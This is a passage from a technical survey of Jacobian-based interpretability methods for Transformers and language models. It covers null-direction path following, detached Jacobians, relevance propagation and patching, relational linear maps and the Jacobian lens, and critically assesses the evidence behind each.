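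The simplest check is to recompute the Jacobian at nearby inputs to which the explanation should also apply, such as a paraphrase or the same prompt with an irrelevant word changed. The sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, so the comparison should use absolute cosine similarity. Random directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so almost any similarity looks high compared with theirs. The 32° rotation in the first example corresponds to a similarity of 0.85. Publishing the neighbouring singular values alongside the direction lets readers judge the gap between them. If single vectors disagree between inputs but the subspaces agree, the explanation should refer to the subspace.

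A direction that passes still needs testing with finite steps in both directions along v₁, at the size the explanation is about. It helps to compare the measured change with both the first-order prediction and the effects of equally long steps along v₂ and v₃. If those steps change the model's behaviour in the same way, the explanation isn't specific to v₁.

The step also needs a comparison with steps in random directions. For very small steps, v₁ has the largest effect by definition. Beating ordinary random directions at a larger step shows that v₁ still works at that size, but is little evidence of what v₁ represents. Random directions with the same covariance as real activations are a harder test, because they favour the directions in which activations normally vary. Random mixtures of the leading singular vectors are the hardest test. If these produce the claimed behaviour as well as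 v₁ does, v₁ has no special role within the subspace they span.

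## Following null directions to inputs with the same output

Any combination of null directions is also a null direction, so when a model has many of them, it hardly matters which one we follow. Benfenati and colleagues use this freedom to move through a Transformer's input space while keeping the output the same. A path may have a thousand steps, each based on a new Jacobian, so the method requires the model to be smooth along the whole path.

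### Distance measured by change of output

The method measures the length of a small input step v by how much the step changes the output. The squared length is vᵀJᵀJv = ‖Jv‖², and the matrix JᵀJ is called the pullback metric because it carries distances in the output back to the input. Adding up these lengths along a path gives the distance that the output travels. If every step is null, the path has length zero and the output never changes. The inputs that such paths can reach from x form the equivalence class of x.

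All inputs in a class share an output, but the class may not contain every input with that output. For example, x² has the same value at −1 and 1 but different values everywhere in between, so −1 and 1 lie in different classes.

These equivalence classes can have many dimensions. A classifier with ten classes has nine independent outputs because its probabilities add up to one, so by the reasoning of *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* its metric has rank nine. For images of 28 × 28 pixels, that leaves 775 null directions at each input. Benfenati and Marta (2024), in *A singular Riemannian Geometry Approach to Deep Neural Networks III*, subtract all ten outputs and get 774. They calculate that following every null direction both ways would produce more than 10²³²⁹ points after ten rounds, so they take a random walk instead.

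### The algorithm

There are two versions, SiMEC for staying in the class and SiMExp for leaving it. They differ only in the third step:

1. Convert the words or image patches to embeddings and choose which ones may change.
2. Compute the Jacobian of the model's output with respect to those embeddings, and form JᵀJ.
3. Find the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. SiMEC picks one at random from those with eigenvalue zero, and SiMExp from those with nonzero eigenvalues.
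4. Move a short distance along that eigenvector and go back to step 2.
5. Clip the final embeddings to the range that the embedding layer can produce, and decode them into words or patches.

The step length is η√(λₘᵢₙ/λₘₐₓ), where λₘᵢₙ and λₘₐₓ are the smallest and largest nonzero eigenvalues and η is a multiplier. This formula ignores curvature, which determines how quickly a straight step leaves the set of inputs with the same output. For a two-class classifier, which has only one nonzero eigenvalue, the square root is 1 however sharply the model curves.

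For images, Benfenati and colleagues decode by inverting the embedding layer. For text, they use the layers of a BERT model trained to fill in missing words. If the model under study is a classifier, these layers come from a second model with the same architecture.

Finding all the eigenvectors takes a lot of computation, which grows with the cube of the number of embedding entries. For one common vision Transformer, Bond and colleagues put the size of the metric at about 4 × 10¹⁰ entries. To stay in the class without computing the eigenvectors, one can take a random vector and subtract its projection onto the space spanned by the output gradients. This needs only two gradients for a three-class model.

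### Experiments on images and text

Benfenati and colleagues trained one vision Transformer on MNIST (handwritten digits) and one on CIFAR10 (small photographs of objects). For text, they used two pretrained BERT models. One classified comments from the Measuring-Hate-Speech dataset as neutral, offensive or hate speech, and the other filled gaps in sentences from WinoBias, a test of gender bias. Each run took 1,000 steps. In the main results, each run could change every patch of an image but only the most important token of a text.

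The table shows the average probability of the original class at the end, and how often two classes swapped places in the model's ranking during runs with η = 10.

| Dataset | Original class, SiMEC | Original class, SiMExp | Swaps, SiMEC | Swaps, SiMExp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 11.9 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.12 | 18.7 |
| Measuring-Hate-Speech | 0.88 | 0.44 | 0 | 3.6 |
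| WinoBias | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0 | 3.3 |

SiMEC kept the probabilities nearly constant, and SiMExp changed them. The comparison method followed the gradient and added noise at right angles to it. Following the gradient is bound to change the output, so SiMEC could easily do better at preserving it.

Comparing SiMEC with random steps would have been a harder test. In the hate-speech model, a single token's embedding has 768 entries, and at most two directions affect the three probabilities. A random step's component in those two directions is only about 5% of the step's length. If the directions stayed fixed, these components would add up to about 1.6 step lengths after 1,000 random steps, because most of them cancel. A random walk might therefore preserve the output almost as well as SiMEC, without any Jacobian.

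The first version of the paper, from 2024, did compare SiMEC with random trial and error, on a small MNIST model. In the 339 seconds SiMEC needed to produce 1,000 images, trial and error produced up to 36,000. On average, only 19 of these had enough contrast to be useful, whereas all of SiMEC's did. But trial and error tended to drift towards blank or noisy images, so the comparison shows the value of small, controlled steps more than that of null directions.

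That version also compared the eigenvalue-based importance scores with the words that people marked as reasons for labelling a text hateful. The average cosine similarity was 0.707, against 0.700 for the existing Relevancy method. Benfenati and colleagues take this as proof that their score is better, but a difference of 0.007 is too small to support that when the standard deviation across texts is about 0.3.

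### Testing the assumptions

The proofs assume that each layer multiplies its input by a full-rank matrix, adds a constant and applies a smooth function with a smooth inverse. Benfenati and colleagues say that Transformers qualify because their components are smooth, but smoothness alone doesn't meet this assumption. The activation function GELU has no inverse because it falls before it rises, and attention doesn't have the assumed form. Dense Transformers are smooth, although expert routing would add jumps that a path could cross.

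These departures matter because they can change the rank of the Jacobian, and the theory requires constant rank. If the rank varies, so does the dimension of the classes. Benfenati and Marta show this for ReLU with the function max(0, 3x₁) on three-dimensional space. Where x₁ is positive, each class is a plane, but all points with x₁ ≤ 0 form a single three-dimensional class. They also extend the theory to residual connections and state that these meet its assumptions, but a residual block can lose rank too. For example, the one-dimensional block x − sin x has zero slope at x = 0 and positive slope nearby.

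The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that the constant-rank assumption mostly holds for a dense Transformer with a smooth activation. The model is analytic, so its Jacobian has the same, maximal rank everywhere except on a set of zero volume.

In practice, it is hard to decide which eigenvalues count as zero. Rounding can even make some of them negative, as *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* points out. Forming JᵀJ makes this worse because it squares the singular values of J. In float32, rounding can then hide the eigenvalue of a direction whose singular value is below about 1/4,096 of the largest. In the Llama example of Islam and colleagues, where the largest singular value was 615, a direction with a singular value of 0.15 could be mistaken for a null direction. Computing the singular values of J directly avoids the squaring.

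The WinoBias model may have had almost no exact null directions. BERT assigns probabilities to about 30,000 tokens, and the one embedding that could change has 768 entries. If the metric included all of these probabilities, the only guaranteed null directions would be the one or two that come from normalisation. SiMEC would then mostly have followed directions with small effects on the output.

The remaining assumption is that the null eigenvectors vary smoothly from point to point. *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* notes that the eigenvectors of a changing matrix need not even be continuous in general. If the rank is constant, the null space as a whole does vary smoothly and has a smooth basis, at least locally. But software isn't guaranteed to return that basis, because the null eigenvectors all have eigenvalue zero, with no spectral gap between them.

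This does little harm to SiMEC, since a step along any null vector keeps the output the same to first order. But when there is only one null direction, the software can still flip its sign and reverse the path. The earlier paper prevents these reversals by flipping any eigenvector that points against the previous step.

### How errors build up

Even with perfect eigenvectors, a straight step leaves a curved set. One example in *A singular Riemannian geometry approach to Deep Neural Networks II* has a metric with rows (x², x) and (x, 1). This is JᵀJ for the function

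f(x, y) = x²/2 + y,

whose sets of equal output are parabolas. The null direction at (x, y) is (1, −x), and a step (s, −xs) along it raises the output by exactly s²/2. To move a distance of 1 in x with steps of 0.1, we need ten steps, and the output rises by 0.05. With steps of 0.01 it rises by only 0.005, but we need a hundred Jacobians.

The same holds in general. If L bounds the second derivative, a null step of length s changes the output by at most Ls²/2. A path of length ℓ takes ℓ/s steps, so its total drift is at most

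(ℓ/s) × Ls²/2 = Lℓs/2.

Halving the step size halves this bound but doubles the computation. If the number of steps is fixed instead, as in the experiments, making each step ten times longer allows a hundred times as much drift. Clipping at the end adds further error because it can move the embeddings in directions that aren't null.

A correction after each step can stop the drift from accumulating. In *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023) used such a correction to turn one photograph gradually into another while the model stayed confident in the original class. They took steps towards the second photograph, removing the part of each step that lay along the gradient. Curvature could still lower the confidence, so they added a small adjustment to raise it again.

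They tried this on about 1,000 photographs with five targets each. The final images were almost identical to their targets, with a similarity score of 0.99 for the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 0.97 for the Transformer DeiT-S, where 1 is a perfect match. One image looked like a Scottish terrier, but the model classified it as a goose with very high confidence. On straight lines from the original photographs to the final images, DeiT-S had an average confidence of 0.94 in the original class, compared with 0.85 for the originals. The correction therefore kept the confidence high but not constant. To keep the images in one equivalence class, it would have to push the output back toward its original value.

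### Real prompts are isolated points

Nikolaou and colleagues prove a result that seems to rule out such sets. In a decoder-only Transformer, which reads text from left to right, different prompts almost surely produce different final states at the last token. The theorem assumes analytic components, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of gradient-descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1.

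The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' last-token states as an analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of zero volume. This one is not zero everywhere, because some choice of weights always separates the two prompts. For example, one attention head can copy the first token that differs to the last position. Randomly initialised weights therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one, and gradient descent almost surely never reaches weights that make the states equal.

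Collisions can still result from rounding or from deliberate constructions, such as giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models.

Sets of inputs with equal output still exist, because embeddings, unlike prompts, can vary continuously. Suppose we scatter a million points at random on a sheet of paper. Almost surely, no two are equally far from the centre, even though each lies on a circle of points that are. Prompts are like the scattered points. Their number is enormous but finite, and the rest of embedding space, where most of any path lies, corresponds to no text.

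So if the output is the last-token state, an exact null path from one prompt almost surely never reaches another. Any new words at the end of the path come from the decoder, which replaces the final embeddings with tokens. The theorem doesn't cover class probabilities or bidirectional models like BERT, but two prompts seem unlikely to give exactly the same output there too. Approximate matches are common and are enough for most explanations. Two comments whose class probabilities agree to three decimal places are equivalent for practical purposes, even though their internal states differ.

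### What a path between prompts explains

For images, the gap between embeddings and real inputs is small, because a slightly altered image is still an image. The goose that looks like a terrier could be given to the model, so it shows a real failure to detect a change. But there is usually no word halfway between two words' embeddings, so a path through that region describes how the model would respond to inputs it never receives as text.

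Benfenati and colleagues' first answer was that they study the space of embeddings, not sentences or images. They also ran the model on the decoded inputs, and in the published version they compared its predictions with those for the embeddings. They used the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of change needed to turn one distribution into the other. The median distance was 0 for SiMEC and 0.049 for SiMExp. When SiMExp's predictions for an embedding and its decoded input disagreed, they came to agree later in the run in only 10.9% of cases.

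A median of 0 is less impressive if the decoded inputs barely changed. The average difference between successive decoded inputs was 0.002 for SiMEC, compared with 0.083 for SiMExp. In one example with an abusive comment, SiMEC's embeddings after 760 steps decoded to the original comment word for word. SiMExp's version replaced two tokens, and the model's label changed from offensive to hate speech. The SiMExp result is evidence about real text only because the researchers ran the model on the new sentence. They used the path to find a candidate sentence and did not compare this method with simply swapping words.

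The objection that no text corresponds to these inputs is weaker for internal activations, since steering also creates activations that no prompt produces. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) applies the null-space argument to these activations. If n is a null direction, the steering vectors v and v + n have the same first-order effect, so we can't tell from that effect which one represents a concept such as politeness.

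The argument is sound for one prompt and small pushes. But null directions change from prompt to prompt, while the definition of equivalent vectors requires the same output for every prompt and strength. A model also has far more logits than activation entries, so a large exact null space isn't guaranteed. The argument relies on low effective rank, but a Jacobian can have low effective rank without any zero singular values.

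Their experiments don't settle this, because they used random unit vectors at right angles to v instead of computed null directions. Adding these vectors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B changed scores for five traits by 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average, below their threshold of 0.2 for a negligible effect. But each score is a single number, and a random vector is nearly perpendicular to its gradient, so the scores could stay nearly constant even if the Jacobian had no null directions. In a second test with 50 random vectors per trait, the average change exceeded 0.2 for sentiment in both models and for politeness in Llama. A direct test would compute null directions on some prompts, add them at the same length as the steering vector, and compare all the logits on new prompts.

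## Exact linear reconstruction by freezing the nonlinear parts

A Transformer is nonlinear because its attention weights, normalisation factors and activation gates all change with the input. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) holds them at their current values before differentiating. This gives one matrix for each input token, and together these matrices reproduce the model's output for that input exactly. However, they can still give incorrect predictions of how the output changes when the input changes.

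### One matrix per token

Each nonlinear component has the form A(x)·x, where A(x) depends on the input x. Freezing A(x) leaves a linear map.

| Component | Output | Frozen part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | Σ pⱼW_Vxⱼ | Weights pⱼ |
| RMSNorm | x/r | Root mean square r |
| SiLU activation | x·sigmoid(x) | sigmoid(x) |
| Gated MLP | SiLU(Wx) ⊙ Zx | SiLU(Wx) |

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and W and Z are learned matrices. The model runs as usual, but the differentiation software treats the frozen parts as constants, which programmers call detaching them. The result is the detached Jacobian, with one matrix J⁺ᵢ for each token's embedding xᵢ. The model's final vector y, from which it computes the logits, is then

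y = Σ J⁺ᵢxᵢ.

The exact sum requires a model without bias terms, because a bias adds a constant that isn't multiplied by the input. GPT-2 has biases, so the sum would leave a remainder. The activation function must also be zero at zero. SiLU, GELU and ReLU meet this condition, but the plain sigmoid, which is 0.5 at zero, does not.

Golden tested Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, up to Qwen 3 14B, and found relative errors below 10⁻¹³ in double precision (64-bit arithmetic). The method also worked on versions of Phi 4, Ministral and OLMo 2. The paper's first version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), reports errors of about 10⁻⁶ in float32 and 10⁻³ in float16, and includes a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compressed to four bits. Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input gave a result far from the output.

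The small error confirms that the software froze the right parts, but it doesn't show that the model is simple. For any function f and nonzero input x, the matrix f(x)xᵀ/‖x‖² also maps x exactly to f(x). The detached Jacobian is more informative than this matrix because it is computed from the model's own weights and attention patterns, but the reconstruction's accuracy isn't evidence of that advantage.

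### What the singular vectors decode to

Golden decomposed each token's matrix into singular vectors and looked for the tokens closest to them. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama 3.2 3B predicts "most". The leading output directions decoded to candidates such as "most" and "first". The input directions decoded to "bridge", "Marin" and "is", along with tokens that had no clear connection to the prompt. (These input directions are singular vectors of the frozen matrix, not Jacobian eigendirections.)

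Readable tokens appeared only in later layers. In Qwen 3 14B, words about bridges and roads were clear by layer 25. In Llama 3.2 3B, which has 28 layers, the plausible continuation "only" appeared in layer 19.

Golden also compared Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 4B on 100 short phrases. For 21 of them, the first output direction in both models decoded to common, grammatically likely next words. For 38, Qwen's later directions included related words in other languages. After "The broken", for example, they decoded to Chinese words for bicycle, vase, necklace and window. These counts come from reading lists of decoded tokens, without comparing them to lists from other matrices.

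The first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen and 1.06 in Llama. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so a value near 1 means one direction dominates. Golden concludes that language models operate in extremely low-dimensional subspaces. However, a matrix with one singular value of 1 and a hundred of 0.01 also has a stable rank of 1.01, and its output for an input with little of the leading direction would depend on the other hundred. Stable rank is never higher than the effective rank that Fernando and Guitchounts used, so the two can't be compared directly.

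When one direction dominates a matrix, nearly everything that matrix contributes lies along its first output direction. The contributions add up to a vector that decodes to the predicted token. So if the first token's matrix supplies much of that sum, its first output direction will tend to decode to likely next words.

The only intervention test was a small steering experiment. Golden computed the detached Jacobian up to an intermediate layer for "The Golden Gate", multiplied a new prompt's embeddings by it, and blended the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in unrelated sentences.

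Golden takes this as validation that the matrices capture semantic representations, but calls the results a pilot and gives one example per model. The more one singular value dominates, the closer the matrix comes to adding the same direction for every new prompt, much as an ordinary steering vector does. The experiment does not compare the matrices with such a vector. It also does not test whether moving an embedding along a leading input direction changes the output as the matrix predicts.

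### The right value with the wrong slope

By the product rule, a small change dx in the input of f(x) = A(x)x changes the output by

df = A(x)dx + (dA)x.

The detached Jacobian keeps the first term and drops the second, which comes from the change in A. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) derives the same split for image Transformers and states that the frozen matrix does not describe local sensitivity.

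SiLU multiplies x by sigmoid(x). At x = 2, sigmoid(x) is 0.881, and multiplying x by this frozen coefficient gives the correct output, 1.762. The true slope is 1.091, because the sigmoid also rises with x. The table compares how well the frozen coefficient and the true slope predict several changes.

| Change in x | Actual change in output | Predicted by true slope | Predicted by frozen factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
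| 2 to 3 | 1.096 | 1.091 | 0.881 |
| −3 to −2 | −0.096 | −0.088 | 0.047 |
| 2 to 0 | −1.762 | −2.182 | −1.762 |
| −3 to 0 | 0.142 | −0.264 | 0.142 |

From 2 to 3, the true slope gives the change in output almost exactly, while the frozen factor gives a change about 20% too small. From −3 to −2, the frozen factor has the wrong sign. At x = 2, the frozen prediction stays about 19% too low however short the step, so its linearisation radius is zero for any tolerance stricter than that.

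In the last two rows, where the input goes to zero, the frozen factor is exact, unlike the true slope. The frozen factor is the output divided by the input, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the current point. This is the average slope between zero and x, while the derivative is the slope at x.

For RMSNorm, the frozen matrix and the true Jacobian differ only along the input x. At x = (3, 4), both multiply a step perpendicular to x by 0.283. If we double x, the frozen map doubles its output from (0.849, 1.131) to (1.697, 2.263), while RMSNorm's actual output stays the same. Freezing therefore removes the Jacobian's null direction along x and makes RMSNorm appear sensitive to the length of x.

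In a ReLU network without biases, the two matrices coincide because ReLU multiplies its input by either 0 or 1, and this factor stays constant near almost every input. Golden builds on work by Mohan and colleagues (2019), who used this property to study image-denoising networks. The Jacobian of these networks gives both the exact output and the exact response to small changes. In a Transformer, the frozen factors change continuously with the input, so the matrix obtained by freezing them gives the exact output but not the exact response to small changes.

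The title of Golden's first version claimed local linearity. The published version calls the models "pointwise" linear and says each matrix is valid only at the input where it was computed. Golden expects the matrices to be extremely different even at nearby inputs, but did not measure how quickly they change.

Golden argues that this matters less for language models because real inputs are always tokens, so there is little need to explore the space around an embedding. This is reasonable if the aim is to explain one output. But if an explanation implies that a different word would have changed the answer, supporting it requires the model's response to that word, and changing the word changes the matrices.

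Golden acknowledges that the method is also limited by the computation it requires. Every prompt needs a new calculation, which took about 10 seconds for eight tokens in Llama 3.2 3B. A faster approximation found the 16 leading singular vectors for prompts of up to 100 tokens in Gemma 3 4B. Golden also notes that the analysis so far covers a limited range of examples.

### Dividing an output among its inputs

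The frozen matrices are better suited to dividing an output among the tokens that produced it, because the contributions J⁺ᵢxᵢ add up exactly to the output. The usual gradient-based alternative, gradient × input, multiplies each input entry by its derivative, and the results are not guaranteed to add up to the output.

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) showed in *XAI for Transformers* how badly this fails at LayerNorm. The scores at the layer's input add up to only ε/(variance + ε) of the scores at its output. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and a variance of 1, about one part in 100,000 remains. Ali and colleagues call this relevance collapse. It happens because scaling the input to LayerNorm barely changes the output.

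They fixed this by freezing the normalisation factors and attention weights and then computing gradient × input. This is a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass an output score backwards, dividing it among each layer's inputs while trying to preserve the total. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) had already shown that one common LRP rule replaces each activation's derivative with f(z)/z, its output divided by its input. For SiLU, this ratio is the sigmoid factor that Golden freezes. Golden's main addition is to keep the full matrix for every token, whereas LRP usually produces scores for one chosen output.

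An exact reconstruction doesn't determine how to divide the output among the inputs, however. Take a gated unit that computes SiLU(x₁)·x₂ at x₁ = x₂ = 1, with output 0.731. Golden's rule freezes SiLU(x₁), which assigns all 0.731 to x₂ and nothing to x₁. Freezing sigmoid(x₁) and x₂ instead assigns everything to x₁. The "half rule" that *RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) uses for gated models assigns 0.366 to each input. All three divisions are exact, and the choice between them is a convention.

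Attention raises the same problem. When the attention weights are frozen, a token gets credit for the information a head copies from it, but not for causing the head to attend to it. *A Mixture-Gated Theory of Anisotropic Representation Dynamics in Transformers* (2026) derives the query and key terms that freezing leaves out. Researchers who trace circuits often accept this omission. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), for instance, uses a Jacobian with all nonlinearities frozen to map how internal features influence one another. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, separately explain why each head attends where it does.

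### Tests that remove or alter inputs

Recent tests mostly favour relevance propagation over plain gradients. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) examined 60 cases in which a language model failed a task, and perturbed the tokens that each method ranked highest. Fixing a failure took 3.7 tokens with the gradient, 2.0 with Ali and colleagues' method, and 1.7 with AttnLRP, a related method that also passes relevance through the softmax. The small gap between the last two suggests that freezing the attention weights did little harm in these cases.

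In *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026), LRP was the most faithful method for every architecture tested, and gradient × input scored far lower. For one model component, switching from AttnLRP to frozen attention weights barely changed the ranking of genes, with a correlation of 0.999 within cells and 0.946 across all cells. *From Clever Hans to Hypotheses* (2026) also found a large advantage for LRP in Transformers that classify brain recordings.

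Wróbel and colleagues tested image models on grids of four pictures and measured what share of the positive attribution fell on the picture that matched the chosen class. Random attribution would score 25%. Gradient × input scored 30% to 33%, and DAVE scored 51% to 66%. But DAVE also averages its frozen matrices over 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of the image, so freezing accounts for only part of the improvement.

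Tests of this kind suit frozen methods because removing an input resembles moving a SiLU's input to zero, and the frozen SiLU factor gives the exact change in output for that move. In a whole network the match is only approximate, because removing one token also changes the attention weights and normalisation factors that the method froze.

### Predicting the effect of a patch

Jafari and colleagues set a harder test, replacing the activation with its value on another prompt instead of removing it. Their method, relevance patching (RelP), is attribution patching with the gradient replaced by an LRP coefficient. In these experiments, it freezes normalisation factors and activation gates but not attention weights. They used 100 pairs of prompts from the two-people task used in earlier tests of attribution patching, with the names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. The table gives the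 correlation between estimated and measured patching effects, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Patched activation | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| MLP outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

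RelP had the higher correlation in 23 of 24 comparisons across all eight models, even though its frozen coefficients are not the models' true derivatives. This is possible because patches are large steps, and the true first-order prediction is often inaccurate over large steps too. An average slope over that distance can be more useful than the exact slope at the starting point.

The correlations don't measure whether the estimated effects are the right size, since estimates that were all half the true value would still correlate perfectly. The results are also much weaker for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, than for GPT-2, so RelP may be less reliable in the models people most want to explain.

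It isn't clear which frozen part helps most. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) found that removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Small through fine-tuning did not make attribution patching on the residual stream more accurate, even though normalisation is an obvious candidate. As with the LayerNorm-free GPT-2 Large, other layers may have compensated, or most of the error may come from elsewhere. Jafari and colleagues froze normalisation and activations together in every model, so their results can't show how much each contributed.

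*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a stated family of interventions within a stated tolerance. This definition fits the mixed evidence, because frozen coefficients can be faithful for swapping two names and unfaithful for a small nudge to the same activation. Anyone using them for prediction should measure the effects of a sample of the intended interventions and compare the results with both the frozen and the true first-order predictions.

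## Averaging Jacobians over many texts

Golden's frozen matrices reproduce the output for one prompt exactly, but every new prompt needs new matrices. Averaging ordinary Jacobians over many texts gives one matrix per layer, which can be applied to any prompt with a single matrix multiplication. But the average may not describe anything about the individual prompts that go into it.

### Decoding facts with a mean Jacobian

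In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) used averaged Jacobians to study how language models recall facts. In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", let s be an intermediate-layer activation at the last token of the name, and let o be the final vector from which the model predicts "trumpet". They asked whether a single linear map could take s to o for every musician.

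To build the map, they computed the Jacobian of o with respect to s for eight musicians and averaged the results to get a matrix W. They also averaged the difference between o and Ws to get a constant vector b. The prediction for a new musician is

βWs + b,

where β is a number chosen once per model.

If first-order predictions were accurate from one musician to another, β would be 1. But the changes W predicted were too small, so the researchers used β = 2.25 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They attribute this to layer normalisation, which can leave the direction of a predicted change right but its size wrong. Plateaus could have the same effect. In the 20-layer toy model, the slope is 0.012 at both natural states, so the average slope is also 0.012, but the output differs by 1 between them. β would have to be about 87 to predict that difference.

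The researchers tested 47 relations and counted how often the map's top token matched the model's. In 48% of the relations, the tokens matched for most subjects. For the names of company CEOs, no linear method they tried matched more than 6% of the time, although GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly. Linear regression on the same eight examples did worse than the mean Jacobian. This makes sense because eight pairs of inputs and outputs determine a map along at most seven directions, while every Jacobian contains slopes for all 4,096 directions.

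In later work, *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* applied each relation's map to the subjects of all the other relations, and concluded that the maps extract coarse properties that many relations share. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* tested linearity without Jacobians and found that it varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the question. But *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that W worked nearly as well without b for relations between word forms.

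### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, averaged over ordinary text instead of examples of one relation. For each layer ℓ, their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the matrix

J̄ = mean of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t),

where h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t. The mean covers 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, every position t in them, and every position t′ from t onwards. It therefore includes effects on later tokens as well as on the next one.

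To read an activation h, they compute

softmax(W_U norm(J̄h)),

where W_U is the matrix that turns final vectors into logits, and look at the highest-ranked tokens. Each row of W_U J̄ is a J-lens vector, a direction in the residual stream that belongs to one token in the vocabulary. Replacing J̄ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens, an older method that decodes intermediate activations as if they were final ones.

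Each sequence needs one forward pass, plus one backward pass for every dimension of the residual stream. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 1,000 sequences need about four million backward passes, which can run in batches. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that the reference code skips the first 16 positions of each sequence because their activations are atypical.

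The lens multiplies J̄ by the entire activation instead of a small step and adds no constant, so its readout is not a first-order prediction. It ranks tokens by how much the activation would contribute to them on average, which can differ a lot from what the model is about to write. In most layers, the J-lens matched the model's next-token distribution less closely than the logit lens did. Gurnee and colleagues don't mind this, because they want to find the concepts a model uses on the way to its answer.

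### Do the directions work?

To test this, they wrote six sets of prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept. For example, completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires "spider". On all six sets, the J-lens ranked the intermediate concept higher than the logit lens and the tuned lens did. The tuned lens, which uses a linear map plus a constant, trained for each layer to match the model's final prediction, often showed the answer instead of the intermediate concept.

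*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic requested, suggests this is because a regression learns everything that tends to accompany a concept, including what later layers will infer from it, while a derivative measures only the effect of slightly increasing the concept. The review also notes that J-lens variants restricted to a single position were only mildly better than the logit lens in these tests, so most of the measured advantage comes from including effects on later tokens.

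Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the activations. They took the part of an activation in the plane of the "spider" and "ant" vectors, wrote it as a combination of the two, swapped the coefficients and left the rest of the activation unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the answer matching the swapped-in concept 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Removing the intermediate concept's J-lens vector from the activations changed the output about twice as much as removing its logit-lens or tuned-lens vector.

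These interventions are finite steps, so averaging derivatives evidently finds directions that still work well beyond the infinitesimal range. The tests provide less evidence about whether the size of an effect is predictable. In a larger set of 192 swaps, 76 succeeded at normal strength and 101 at double strength. Doubling the strength may help because a J-lens vector captures only part of a concept, as expected in the review, or because a normal swap stops short of a boundary between stable regions.

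*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) provides independent evidence that the directions aren't sampling noise. Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 language models from five families arrange the J-lens vectors of 1,456 words, using a score that is about 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for matching ones. Between families, the score rose from 0.50 at the first block to 0.78 in late layers. The rows of W_U without the Jacobian scored 0.64. The averaged Jacobian therefore adds structure that different models share in late layers, but makes the models look less alike at the first block.

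### A few large Jacobians dominate

The J-lens beat both alternatives with as few as ten sequences, and more text improved it only modestly. Ten sequences still provide a lot of data, since each contains over 8,000 pairs of positions t and t′.

The individual Jacobians differ greatly in size. Gurnee and colleagues found them heavy-tailed enough that the averaging method sometimes matters, so they tried medians and outlier filters. The results were fairly consistent across the variants they compared.

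Yan and colleagues measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions and found that a small fraction of pairs accounted for most of the total. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or a close neighbour. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The ordinary average therefore already reflects a minority of positions, and averaging only over the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest Jacobians improved the readouts.

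Steep boundaries can produce such heavy tails. The sigmoid of 1000x is again an example. If x is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average slope is about 0.4, but nearly all of it comes from the 0.4% of inputs between −0.005 and 0.005. About two thirds of samples of 100 inputs include none from that interval, and their average slope is close to zero. Each derivative describes the function only near one input, and averaging can make up for this only if the sample includes enough of the rare inputs where the function is steep.

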